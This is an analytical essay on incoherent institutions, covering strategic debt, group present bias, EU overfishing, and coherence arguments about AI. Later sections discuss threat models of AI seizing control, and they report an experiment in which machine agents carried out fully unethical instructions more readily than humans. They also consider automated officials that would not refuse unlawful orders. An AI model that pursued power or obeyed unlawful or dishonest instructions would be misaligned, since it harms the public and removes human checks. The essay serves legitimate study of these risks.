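A government that expects to lose office has a reason to spend now and leave the debt to its opponents. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) models this with governments that disagree about how to divide public spending between two goods. In the model, debt ends up higher than a social planner weighing everyone's interests would choose.

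A simplified version with two periods shows why. Suppose the Parks Party cares only about parks and the Roads Party only about roads. The state collects 100 in taxes each period, and the party in office spends all the available money on its favorite. Spending S on parks is worth √S to the Parks Party, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. If that party governs first, it can borrow an amount b without interest, and whoever governs next must repay it. With a probability p of winning the next election, the party chooses b to maximize

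√(100 + b) + p × √(100 − b).

The best choice is the point where one more borrowed unit adds as much value now as it is expected to cost later:

1/√(100 + b) = p/√(100 − b), which gives b = 100 × (1 − p²)/(1 + p²).

A party that is sure to win borrows nothing, because it would only be taking money from its own later budget. A party with an even chance of winning borrows 60, so it spends 160 now and leaves 40 for later. Either party would do the same, so the state borrows 60 whichever one governs first.

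A party in office with an even chance of winning again gains by borrowing, which raises its expected value from 15 to 15.8. But when a coin toss decides both elections, each party can expect only 9.5 before the first toss if the winner will borrow, compared with 10 if borrowing is impossible. If the parties instead agreed to split the money equally in both periods, each would be sure of 14.1.

Borrowing also depends on how strongly the parties disagree. The last column of the table shows the case where the Parks Party gets half as much value from money its rival spends as from the same amount it spends itself.

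| Chance of winning again | Borrowing if the rival's spending is worth nothing to it | Borrowing if the rival's spending is worth half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 28 | 13 |
| 50% | 60 | 28 |
| 25% | 88 | 44 |

In their fuller model, Alesina and Tabellini found that debt is larger when alternating governments disagree more and when the current one is less likely to win again. They predict that debt levels off rather than growing endlessly, but if a windfall paid it off, the next government would have the same reason to borrow. The state would then exert optimization pressure toward an outcome that neither party values for its own sake.

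Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, considered governments that disagree about how much to spend. A conservative government knows that a bigger-spending one will replace it. If it borrows, its successor inherits the repayments and has less to spend. Public consumption ends up between the levels each government would choose if it stayed in power. The conservative government borrows more than it otherwise would if it is more "stubborn" than its successor, meaning roughly that it cares more about keeping spending at its preferred level than about spreading taxes evenly over time. By similar reasoning, a government that likes to spend may borrow less when it expects a thrifty successor, because low debt makes high spending easier to keep up.

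In the dispute about institutions, it matters what the parties disagree about. Parties that disagree about what to buy both push debt up, but parties that disagree about how much to spend may push in opposite directions, and taking turns in power could leave the debt roughly where it was.

Swedish municipalities fit the second pattern better. Right-wing governments that were certain to lose the next election built up about 15 percent more debt than if they had been certain to win, while left-wing governments built up about 11 percent less. Strategic borrowing therefore had fairly large effects, but they mostly canceled out across the two sides.

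National debts are harder to interpret because so much else affects them. The survey *The Political Economy of Budget Deficits* (Alesina and Perotti, 1995) lists strategic debt as one of six kinds of political explanation, which also include voters who don't understand what deficits cost, coalition governments, and the rules for making budgets. Alternation doesn't guarantee rising debt, either. Britain's debt fell from about 250% of national income after the Second World War to about 50% by the mid-1970s, while Labour and the Conservatives took turns in office. Growth and inflation caused much of the fall and outweighed any strategic borrowing.

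### Why a group can be less patient than it plans to be

A discount factor measures patience. Someone with a factor of 0.9 values a payment of 10 in the next period as much as 9 now, and 10 in two periods as much as 8.1 now. Suppose two partners with factors of 0.5 and 0.9 choose the option with the highest total value, counting each partner's valuation equally.

| Option | Impatient partner | Patient partner | Total |
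|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 14 next period | 7 | 12.6 | 19.6 |
| 10 next period | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 14 in two periods | 3.5 | 11.34 | 14.84 |

Together, the partners choose 10 now over 14 next period, yet they prefer 14 in two periods to 10 in one. Each partner is consistent, since the impatient one always prefers the 10 and the patient one always prefers the 14. But delaying both payoffs shrinks the impatient partner's loss from waiting more than it shrinks the patient partner's gain. When the 10 is available now, the impatient partner loses 3 by waiting for the 14 and the patient one gains 2.6. When both payoffs come one period later, the impatient partner loses only 1.5 and the patient one gains 2.34.

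When the next period arrives, the 10 is available immediately. If the partners add up their values again, they take it. If they face the same choice every period, they always take the 10 and plan to wait next time. After twenty choices, they have received 200 instead of 280. A town council might postpone repairs to its water pipes like this every year, while sincerely planning to start the year after.

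Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that giving the group a single compromise discount factor can't fix this in general. They considered people who each have a constant discount factor and must choose one stream of payments or consumption for all of them. Their two main requirements were unanimity, as in Arrow's theorem, and time consistency, which means that the group's ranking of two plans stays the same if both start later, and doesn't depend on periods in which the plans are identical.

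Any smooth way of scoring plans that meets both requirements must use one member's discount factor. If all members have different discount factors, the group's ranking is that member's ranking, so that member is a dictator.

An example from Jackson and Yariv shows how a compromise fails. One member has a discount factor of 0 and cares only about the first payment. Another has a factor of 1 and counts all payments equally. The group uses the average, 0.5, to choose between two plans with three payments each.

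| Plan | Member with factor 0 | Member with factor 1 | Group with factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 31 | 17 |

Both members prefer the second plan, but the group picks the first. The member with factor 0 ignores the second plan's small middle payment, and for the member with factor 1, the large last payment makes up for it. The group rejects the plan because, under the compromise factor, the last payment no longer makes up for the small middle one.

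The theorem establishes that the group will be inconsistent, but not in which direction. Jackson and Yariv also showed that if members value each period's payment in the same way and the group adds up their values with fixed weights, the group will be present-biased, meaning it is less patient about immediate choices than about distant ones. As choices move further into the future, the group's patience approaches that of its most patient member. The two partners therefore make immediate choices as if their discount factor were 0.7, but plan for the distant future almost as if it were 0.9.

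When a group votes on a single choice between 10 sooner and 14 later, the majority doesn't reverse itself, because each member votes the same way however far off the payments are. With longer streams of payments, voting can produce majority cycles instead. Present bias is therefore a greater risk in groups that weigh how much each member stands to gain or lose than in groups that only count votes.

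Groups that weigh gains can also avoid the reversal, but they have to give something up. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency from time invariance, though an individual with a constant discount factor has both. In that paper, time consistency means that a plan which is best at one date is still best at every later date. Time invariance means that preferences don't change merely because time has passed.

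The partners can keep to their plan if they give up time invariance. In the next period, they would give the impatient partner a weight of 0.5 and the patient one 0.9, as their original plan did. Taking the 10 would then score 14 and waiting 14.84, so they would wait. But the impatient partner's share of the total weight would keep shrinking, to about 5 percent after five periods. A business partner might leave before then, and an elected council would probably restore equal weights after the next election.

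Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people combine the interests of others. At a UCLA laboratory, 60 participants chose payments for groups of three. The experimenters gave group members different discount factors by making "later" payments worth less to some than to others. One choice was between paying the three members 105, 105 and 80 or paying them 32, 144 and 80. With a delay, the payments became 21, 95 and 80 or 6, 130 and 80. Someone who picks the larger total would choose the first option without the delay (290 to 256) and the second option with it (216 to 196).

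Three-quarters of the participants showed a present bias, and only one was time-consistent. About a third acted as if they cared only about the total, while the others also gave some weight to equality. The experiment supports the claim that concern for the total leads to reversals. But the participants chose alone, the money went to other people, and nobody had to wait for it, so the experiment doesn't show how often real committees reverse their plans.

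### Members who draw on the same resource

A group can also damage a resource that all its members need. Suppose five villages fish in the same lake. An extra boatload is worth 1 to the village that catches it, but it reduces future catches by 3 in total, or 0.6 for each village. Each village therefore gains 0.4 by taking an extra boatload, whatever the others do. If all five take one, each gains 1 and loses 3. A single owner of the lake would not take the extra boatloads, because the owner would bear the full loss of 3 from each one.

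The villages may disagree completely about who should fish less, but each one's choice pushes the total catch up. Unlike vote trading, in which members support one another's projects, this requires no deals between villages.

The European Union's fisheries ministers are an example for which there is data. They meet every year to set total allowable catches, which limit how much of each stock the EU's fleets may take. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, recommends a maximum for most of these stocks. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans et al., 2016) compared about 1,500 limits from 2001 to 2015 with the scientific advice.

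On average, the ministers exceeded the advice by 20 percent, or about 471,000 tonnes a year, and they set about seven in ten limits above it. The average somewhat overstates their tendency to exceed the advice, because Carpenter and colleagues counted any limit below the advice as an excess of zero. Random deviations in both directions would therefore also have given a positive average, but they would have put only about half of the limits above the advice.

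The excess varied considerably between states.

| State | Average excess | Tonnes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 37% | 53,367 |
| Portugal | 37% | 15,892 |
| Netherlands | 26% | 43,401 |
| United Kingdom | 20% | 77,077 |
| Denmark | 17% | 89,943 |
| Finland | 10% | 11,473 |

Spain and Portugal would have had to make the deepest cuts to follow the advice, averaging 23 and 24 percent a year. In general, the larger the cut a state faced, the further its limits exceeded the advice. This looks more like resistance to losses than a desire for growth, but it can perpetuate itself. A limit that is too high delays the recovery of the stock, so scientists recommend another cut the next year, which the ministers have the same reason to resist.

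The ministers negotiate in private, so Carpenter and colleagues had to infer which states pushed for higher limits by looking at which ones benefited. Documents obtained through a freedom of information request later supported their inference. *Landing the Blame* (New Economics Foundation, 2019) reports that the states' opening positions closely matched the rankings.

The EU has removed part of the temptation that the villages face by fixing each state's share of a stock according to past catches. Unless it makes a deal with another country, a state can therefore catch more only if the limit rises for everyone. If each village had a fixed fifth of the catch, it could gain an extra boatload only when the total rose by five, and it would then lose three in future catches, so it would vote against the increase.

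Fixed shares should therefore prevent overfishing if ministers care about future catches as much as present ones. But the extra fish are caught this year, and the losses come later, perhaps under another minister. In the lake example, a minister who counts future losses at less than a third of their value would still vote for the increase. So impatience may explain as much of the EU's excess as sharing does.

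The EU also shares some stocks with countries such as Norway and Iceland, which can leave the talks and set their own limits. Where such countries held more than a third of the stock, the average excess was 24 percent, compared with 19 percent elsewhere. The difference is modest, but it fits the idea that sharing stocks without a binding agreement adds to the pressure.

### How far the ministers have corrected the excess

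Ministers kept setting about seven in ten limits above the advice, but the average excess fell from 33 percent in 2001 to 7 percent in 2015. The improvement may have been smaller than this, because LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016) reports an excess of 13 percent for 2016 and no progress from the year before.

In 2013 the EU agreed to end overfishing by 2020. For 2020, ministers set 48 percent of catch limits above scientific advice, up from 42 percent for 2019, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *EU Fisheries Management Still Not in Line With Scientific Advice*. The promise resembles the partners' plan to wait for 14. But the European Parliament also helped shape the 2013 reform and has no formal role in setting the yearly limits, so the reversal may partly reflect a change in who was deciding.

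Progress has been clearer since then. ClientEarth's *Taking stock 2024* (2024), which covers the EU's own stocks and those it shares with the United Kingdom, found that the share of limits above the advice fell from 48 percent in 2020 to 24 percent in 2024. The average limit went from 20 percent above the advice to 3 percent below it. This average includes limits below the advice, so it isn't comparable with the figures from Carpenter and colleagues. According to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities* (2025), the ministers set 81 percent of the 2026 fishing opportunities in the Atlantic and nearby waters in line with advice on maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can support indefinitely.

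A collective body can therefore greatly reduce a push of this kind without settling its members' disagreements. The cause of the improvement is less clear, since the legal deadline, outside scrutiny, Britain's departure from the EU and the recovery of some stocks could all have contributed. The correction also took more than twenty years, and it is incomplete where lower limits would restrict fishing most. In 2024, ClientEarth found that 46 percent of limits for species that boats mainly catch by accident were too high, compared with 9 percent for species they target. A low limit on an accidental catch can force boats to stop fishing for everything else in the same waters.

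Better limits don't guarantee that boats catch fewer fish. Since 2019 the limits have been based on the assumption that crews bring ashore nearly everything they catch, but some still throw fish back without reporting them. Even a limit that matches the scientific advice may allow overfishing. GEOMAR's *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025) describes research by Rainer Froese and colleagues which found that scientists systematically overestimate the size of stocks.

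The pressure remains strong when countries have not agreed on shares, as with mackerel. In 2025, ICES recommended a 70 percent cut, from 576,968 tonnes to 174,357 (Saving Seafood, 2025). The EU proposed following this advice, but most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, where it negotiates with its neighbors, opposed the proposal (European Commission, *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing*, 2025). Other countries could catch any fish that EU boats left in the sea.

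Froese and colleagues want an independent institution to set the EU's limits. Froese told idw (2025), a German science news service, that it would need as much independence as a central bank. The ministers could still argue over their national shares, but they could no longer ease the argument by raising the total.

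## Which harms require a coherent agent

Whether incoherence protects people depends on the harm. An institution can do gradual damage by pushing steadily in one direction, it can resist correction, or it can plan to seize control. The EU's fisheries ministers could set catch limits above scientific advice for years while disagreeing about almost everything else, but a group with so little agreement would probably fail if it tried to overthrow a government.

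### How much consistency each harm needs

Damage accumulates if a body leans one way on a single matter more often than the other. The ministers who set catch limits, for example, didn't need a long-term plan to deplete the fish stocks, and they could have lowered the limits in some years without undoing the harm done in the others.

A group can resist correction only if its members agree to oppose it and keep agreeing for as long as the attempt lasts. The big American cigarette companies competed fiercely for the same smokers and agreed on little except protecting their product. In 1954 most of them jointly published an advertisement questioning the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the industry had deceived the public for more than fifty years.

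A planned seizure of control requires a body to pursue one aim through many interdependent steps and to adapt when opponents respond. In August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials formed an emergency committee, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and hesitated to use force against the crowds around the parliament. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. But groups can succeed at this. The commanders of Chile's armed forces and police took power together in 1973, and military rule lasted until 1990.

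A simple calculation shows how differently inconsistency affects these harms. Suppose a body makes ten decisions, each of which is either a step toward some aim or a step back.

| Chance of a step toward the aim | Average net progress, if steps add up | Chance of taking all ten steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 steps | 100% |
| 90% | 8 steps | 35% |
| 70% | 4 steps | 3% |
| 50% | 0 steps | 0.1% |

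A body that is 70 percent consistent does 40 percent of the damage that a perfectly consistent one would do, but it has almost no chance of completing a plan in which every step must succeed. Resistance to correction falls between the two. If a body loses whenever it fails to mount a united defense, and has a 90 percent chance of mounting one each time, it survives five attempts to correct it 59 percent of the time. With a 70 percent chance of mounting one, it survives only 17 percent of the time.

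The last column assumes that one missed step ruins the plan. If the body could retry a missed step without losing earlier progress, it would need about 14 attempts on average to complete ten steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success. Plotters seldom get that many chances, because their opponents notice. But a takeover so gradual that nobody recognized it would need much less consistency than a coup.

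### Miller's case for cycles

Some political scientists think that incoherence helps keep a democracy stable, as well as making harmful plans fail. According to pluralist theory, democracy works best when many groups with overlapping memberships share power. In *Pluralism and Social Choice*, Nicholas Miller (1983) pointed out that the preference patterns pluralists expect to stabilize a democracy are essentially the ones that produce majority cycles. He concluded that collective rationality may not be an ideal worth endorsing. If any winning coalition can split, today's losers have a reason to keep taking part instead of turning to violence.

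Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, gives a short proof of part of this argument. Suppose an odd number of voters rank some options without ties, and one voter is on the losing side for every pair. The majority's ranking is then the reverse of that voter's ranking, so it cannot contain a cycle. Therefore, if the majority's preferences do form a cycle, no voter loses on every pair.

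In a cycle, the losers can break up a winning coalition by offering one of its members a better deal. If two of three people vote to split $90 equally between themselves, the third can offer one of them $60 and keep $30.

Miller also shows how disagreements that cut across each other spread losses over more people. Suppose a town has to decide whether to build a road and whether to build a school, and 60 percent of residents favor each. The table compares a town where views on the two questions are unrelated with one where the same people favor both.

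| Residents who get their way on | Unrelated views | Same 60 percent favor both |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions | 36% | 60% |
| One question | 48% | 0% |
| Neither question | 16% | 40% |

In both towns, residents get their way 60 percent of the time on average. But in the town with unrelated views, far fewer people lose on everything, and the losers can also bargain. In that town, 48 percent of residents win on only one question. If at least 71 percent of this group care more about the question they lose, they and the 16 percent who oppose both projects form a majority that prefers building neither to building both. This creates a cycle, because majorities also prefer both projects to the road alone, and the road alone to neither. In the other town, the same 60 percent win every vote, and the other 40 percent can't outvote them by bargaining among themselves.

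Miller shows that with four or more options, a group may have no permanent losers even when its majority preferences are consistent. This weakens the objection that cycles are rare, a point Grofman and Uhlaner also noted. If three members have different favorites but share a second choice, that compromise beats every other option, yet each member still wins some votes. Overlapping disagreements can therefore protect people without making the group incoherent.

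### Where disagreement gives no protection

Miller's proof guarantees each voter a win on only one pair of options, and that pair may never come to a vote. Winning votes also doesn't protect voters from harm. In the money pump, each of the three committee members won two of the three votes, and all three ended up worse off.

Splitting a coalition also doesn't help if every possible coalition agrees on the harmful point. Any two members of that committee want a larger budget, so a taxpayer who persuades one of them to change sides on the projects still pays for the increase.

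People without a vote have even less protection, because they can't offer anyone their support. For much of the 20th century, southern US states kept most of their Black citizens from voting. The House of Representatives passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, but southern senators stopped all three, using Senate rules that let a determined minority block a bill. Congress didn't make lynching a federal crime until 2022.

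Rules that require more than a simple majority can weaken the minorities they are meant to protect. Suppose a council has groups of three, three and two members. If a measure needs five votes to pass, any two groups can outvote the third, so all three have the same bargaining power. If it needs six, only the two larger groups can pass it together, and the smallest group's votes no longer matter. Either larger group can also block any repair.

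*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, a group can lose control because it can't agree on a goal or gets stuck while deciding, even if nobody else gains control. A parliament too divided to plan a takeover may also be unable to stop a flood, a polluter or someone else's takeover.

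### Corporations and the argument for AI catastrophe

If incoherence keeps powerful institutions from taking over, it might do the same for AI. Grace tests the standard argument for AI catastrophe by replacing "AI" with "corporation". She outlines the argument in three steps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because goal-directed systems are useful. Second, those goals will probably be very bad for people, because good goals are hard to specify and most goals give a system reasons to gain power. Third, enough systems with such goals would probably take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating resources.

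Most of this argument also applies to corporations. Pursuing goals helps a company make money, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals society would want. A company that pursued only revenue might serve its customers well until it was strong enough to exploit them. Large companies can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. The idea that machine learning may produce goal-directed systems by accident doesn't carry over, but Grace doesn't think the argument depends on it.

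The modified argument seems to imply that corporations will take control from humanity. But few people think corporations threaten human survival, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough to be dangerous. She answers that the argument about AI would then need to include these limits, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. If corporations are safe because they are incoherent, equally incoherent AI systems might be safe too. But a much more capable AI system could be dangerous however incoherent it was, if corporations are safe only because their abilities are limited.

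Two of Grace's other objections concern planned seizures of control. The first is that such a plan makes sense only for someone with long-term goals. A person who wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to improve their chess. The second is that seizing control is difficult and expensive. Suppose a company worth $100 billion would be worth $300 billion after a successful takeover and nothing after a failed one. Its owners would need more than a 1 in 3 chance of success to gain on average. That chance depends on ability, so a company or an AI system could have the same goal for years and become dangerous only once it was capable enough.

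### How corporations differ from the feared AI

People who reject the comparison between corporations and superintelligent AI think corporations lack most of what would make such an AI dangerous. A company far surpasses any individual at work it can divide among thousands of employees, such as designing an airliner, but it may do little better than its best member at tasks that are hard to divide. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each of their moves.

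Companies don't think faster than their employees, can't redesign their employees' brains, and lose a lot of information when people explain things to each other. An advanced AI system might think much faster than people, improve its own design, and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Companies also face governments and rivals of similar strength, while an AI system that improved quickly enough could become much more powerful than its rivals.

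The people inside a company also limit what it does. An executive who arranged the murder of a competitor would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to shareholders. Even a ruthless company employs people who would refuse to help it kill everyone in pursuit of its goal.

Only the conflicts among people inside the company, and perhaps their poor communication, have much to do with coherence. The other differences are about ability and the strength of opponents, so the safety of corporations so far is weak evidence that incoherence would make a highly capable AI system safe. But the differences don't fully rebut Grace's argument either, because each one adds a premise that needs its own evidence. She considers catastrophe from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

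The US Federal Reserve is a more encouraging example. Congress told it to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and a committee whose members often disagree sets interest rates toward those ends, mostly within the law. If an AI system with the same powers behaved as well, many people would say its developers had solved the alignment problem. The Fed makes serious mistakes, but its slowness to raise rates before inflation reached 9 percent in 2022 looks like the result of a bad forecast rather than an attempt to gain power.

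The Fed's record shows that a body can push steadily in one direction without becoming a misaligned optimizer, if people chose that direction. It doesn't show that disagreement caused the good behavior. Laws, public scrutiny and the values of the Fed's staff are at least as likely to explain it.

The Fed is also designed to be difficult to correct. According to The UnPopulist, an online magazine, the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision greatly weakened the independence of other federal agencies but left the Fed's board protected from political interference. That protection helps the Fed resist a president who wants low interest rates before an election, but it would also help the Fed keep a harmful policy.

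### Replacing staff who disagree

The Soviet emergency committee failed partly because soldiers could refuse its orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that automated security forces would weaken this check and give governments less reason to avoid antagonizing the people who serve in security forces.

Civil servants can also slow their leaders down. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the main limit on US presidents' control of the executive branch has always been practical. No one can supervise nearly 3 million employees, who may delay an order, misinterpret it or not know what the president wants. President Harry Truman predicted that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders and nothing would happen.

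Rozenshtein expects AI to remove this limit. A system trained on a president's speeches and orders could apply the president's preferences to thousands of decisions the president never considered, such as rules for wetlands permits. The executive branch's choices would then come much closer to following a single ranking of outcomes. Rozenshtein asks whether the friction such a system would remove is "a feature, not a bug".

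O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, write that human officials, unlike obedient software, may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or because a later administration could prosecute them. Officials may also tell outsiders, as conscientious insiders did when they helped expose the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI systems to obey and keep secrets unless the law requires otherwise. They also expect Congress to have more trouble using AI well because it is, in Shepsle's famous phrase, a "they" and not an "it". Automation could therefore make the executive branch more coherent while Congress, which is supposed to check it, stays divided.

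There is some experimental evidence that AI systems are more obedient than people. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people delegated tasks to human or machine agents. They didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. Cheating in an experiment is very different from carrying out an unlawful government order, though, and newer models may respond differently.

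Even AI systems that refused unlawful orders as often as people do might be less likely to stop an unlawful plan. Suppose a plan needs 20 officials, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 64 percent. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them and all reach the same judgment, the chance is only 5 percent. But if the model reliably recognized and refused such orders, the same uniformity would leave nobody to carry out the plan.

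Designers could try to build resistance to abuse into AI systems and digital institutions. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes earlier proposals for "rebel agents", which can refuse goals that conflict with their own motivations, and for digital institutions that leave people able to disobey. The paper found perhaps only one article that deals directly with enabling AI systems to report wrongdoing. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could alert Congress to abuses or comply automatically with court orders. Such features would help only if the officials they were meant to restrain couldn't switch them off.

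Automation could also reduce some harms. An AI system that handles benefit claims has no salary or promotion that depends on a larger department, so it may put less pressure on the budget than human staff do. Human officials can also delay lawful reforms, not just unlawful orders.

The software itself may become hard to remove. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* argues that automation is making the bureaucracy more permanent. It reports that by April 2026 the US government had listed 3,611 uses of AI in the executive branch, about half of them in operation or on trial. The count doesn't show how many of these systems replaced someone who could have refused an order, so the effect on internal disagreement remains mostly a prediction.

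| Harm | Coherence it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulating damage | A lean in one direction on one matter | Good: EU ministers exceeded scientific advice for years, though they later reduced the excess |
| Resistance to correction | Agreement to block a change for as long as the attempt lasts, or rules that let a few members block it | Good for some bodies: cigarette companies and southern senators held out for decades, but many US agencies could not prevent deep cuts in 2025 |
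| Planned seizure of control | A shared aim through many steps that depend on each other | Mixed: the Soviet committee failed and Chile's commanders succeeded, while the effect of automated staff is untested |

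## What incoherent institutions imply for coherence arguments about AI

People who expect advanced AI to be far more dangerous than a government or a company often also expect it to be far more coherent, usually because of coherence arguments. A system with inconsistent preferences keeps losing things it values, so it has an incentive to change until the losses stop. Institutions have had the same incentive for centuries, so their record is some evidence of how strong that incentive is.

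### From sure losses to expected utility

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He begins with a money pump, in which someone with circular preferences among pizza toppings pays a penny to swap one slice for another and, after two more free swaps, has the original slice back. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because keeping the original slice and the penny is strictly better.

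A hospital administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. Once no such move is left, he is acting as if he put a single price on a life, even if he would never name it. Spending on the 185 American life-saving measures that Tengs and Graham studied was far from consistent with a single price.

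The same reasoning works for someone who values several things and has no fixed exchange rate in mind. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples, whatever she thinks an orange is worth. She couldn't lose apples this way if her trades all fit one set of relative values, which would be her utilities.

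Uncertain choices need weights as well. Suppose someone gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails 0.7. A gamble that gives 0.8 of an apple either way seems worth 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 apples to them, so they will trade a whole apple for it and be certain to lose. If the weights added up to 0.9, they would refuse to trade 1 apple for a gamble that gives 1.1 either way, because it would seem worth only 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Weights that add up to 1, as probabilities do, avoid both mistakes.

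The last step uses the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. But the second choice is just the first preceded by a coin toss that ends the game half the time, so someone who maximizes expected utility would choose the same way in both. Yudkowsky imagines a switch set to the $1 million option. Before the toss, a person with both preferences pays a penny to move it to the $5 million option. If the game continues, they pay another penny to move it back.

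Yudkowsky offers these examples as illustrations and says in a footnote that none of them is a proof. He predicts only that an advanced AI system will by default look roughly like an expected utility maximizer to people who can't see it wasting what it values, though it may have flaws too subtle for them to notice.

### Any behavior maximizes something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that maximizing expected utility doesn't rule out any behavior. Take any system, and give its actions the following utility:

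U(history, action) = 1 if the system would take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise.

The system always gets the highest possible score, even if it is a robot that twitches at random. If each vote the three-member committee casts scores 1, the committee also gets the highest possible score by going around the circle and losing 1.5 from its budget. Every institution is coherent by this standard, and it can't be used to predict whether an AI system will gather resources or resist shutdown. Shah accepts that AI systems may well pursue goals, for example because people build them to, but he argues that this reason is a fact about developers and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

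*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler simply wanted to spend time in Paris, but the airline could claim that it had run a money pump.

One possible repair is to limit what counts as an outcome. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined two ways to do this. If an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, paying to go in a circle is a mistake, as Yudkowsky intends. But this definition also excludes sensible goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and no one could tell from a single moment whether she succeeded. If an outcome is a whole history, her goal is allowed, but so is every other pattern of behavior. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor guide to what real systems will do.

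The problem is easier to manage with institutions, because outsiders can often find out what the members want. The committee counts as incoherent only because the example specifies that its members care about projects and money. Outsiders studying a real ministry can read the law that created it and interview its officials.

Grace answers Shah by looking at conflict within a group. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other choose. Both cars are still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the conflict. An incoherent system may likewise have a reason to change, even if some utility function fits everything it has done so far.

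She adds that Shah's proof concerns what is logically possible, while the dispute about AI mostly concerns what is likely. A company that goes through three chief executives with different views of everything may expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next. If it settles on one view, it will probably pursue something close to one of its old aims with less waste, and is unlikely to conclude that going back and forth was its aim all along. Grace therefore expects systems that become more coherent to become more goal-directed as well, but she doesn't claim to know how strong this effect is.

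Shah largely agreed that the force could turn weak goals into strong ones, but still saw no proof that an intelligent system must have goals. Ngo objected that Grace hadn't explained which internal features count as preferences. He compared utility to a game character's health points, which help predict when the character will die but wouldn't help a doctor build an artificial liver.

### Have institutions become more coherent?

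Institutions usually have at least weak goals, so Grace's force should apply to them. There seems to be no long-run measure of their coherence, but some have clearly tried to improve it. Before 1974, the US Congress passed its spending bills separately and had no regular way of deciding the total. A law that year created budget committees and a yearly resolution on total spending. In 1999 Britain set up what is now the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which compares the cost of most new drugs per year of healthy life with a standard range, much as Yudkowsky's administrator should.

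These repairs are incomplete. Congress finished all its regular spending bills on time in only four of the first fifty years under its new system. In 2010 it created a research institute and barred it from using cost per year of healthy life as a cutoff for recommending treatments. A 2015 law requires federal agencies to raise their maximum fines with inflation every year. After a one-time adjustment, these maximums all rise by the same percentage, which preserves the odd disparity between the fine for endangering a worker and the fine for illegally importing a wild bird.

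*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021; main author Grace) lists conditions that must hold for an incentive for coherence to have any effect. The system must be able to detect its inconsistency and change its own preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to make repair a priority, and the prospect of that loss must motivate the system to become coherent. Institutions often fail each of these conditions.

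Inconsistencies go unnoticed when nobody compares decisions, as with the fines. Even when someone notices, no member bears the whole loss. If inconsistent rules waste $100 million a year in a country with 50 million taxpayers, each taxpayer loses $2 a year, and a legislator who spent a year fixing the rules would also save only $2 a year. Whoever receives the $100 million has a much stronger reason to defend the rules. A committee chair who sets the order of votes may also benefit from keeping a majority cycle.

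Few outsiders exploit institutions systematically, so the losses tend to stay small. When a scheme becomes conspicuous, a government can block it without resolving the inconsistency in its own preferences. Germany closed the gap that made cum-ex trades possible, and Congress let the paper mills' tax credit expire. The three-member committee can do the same by voting on its budget separately. This stops the losses but leaves the cycle in place, and the members then have less reason to resolve it.

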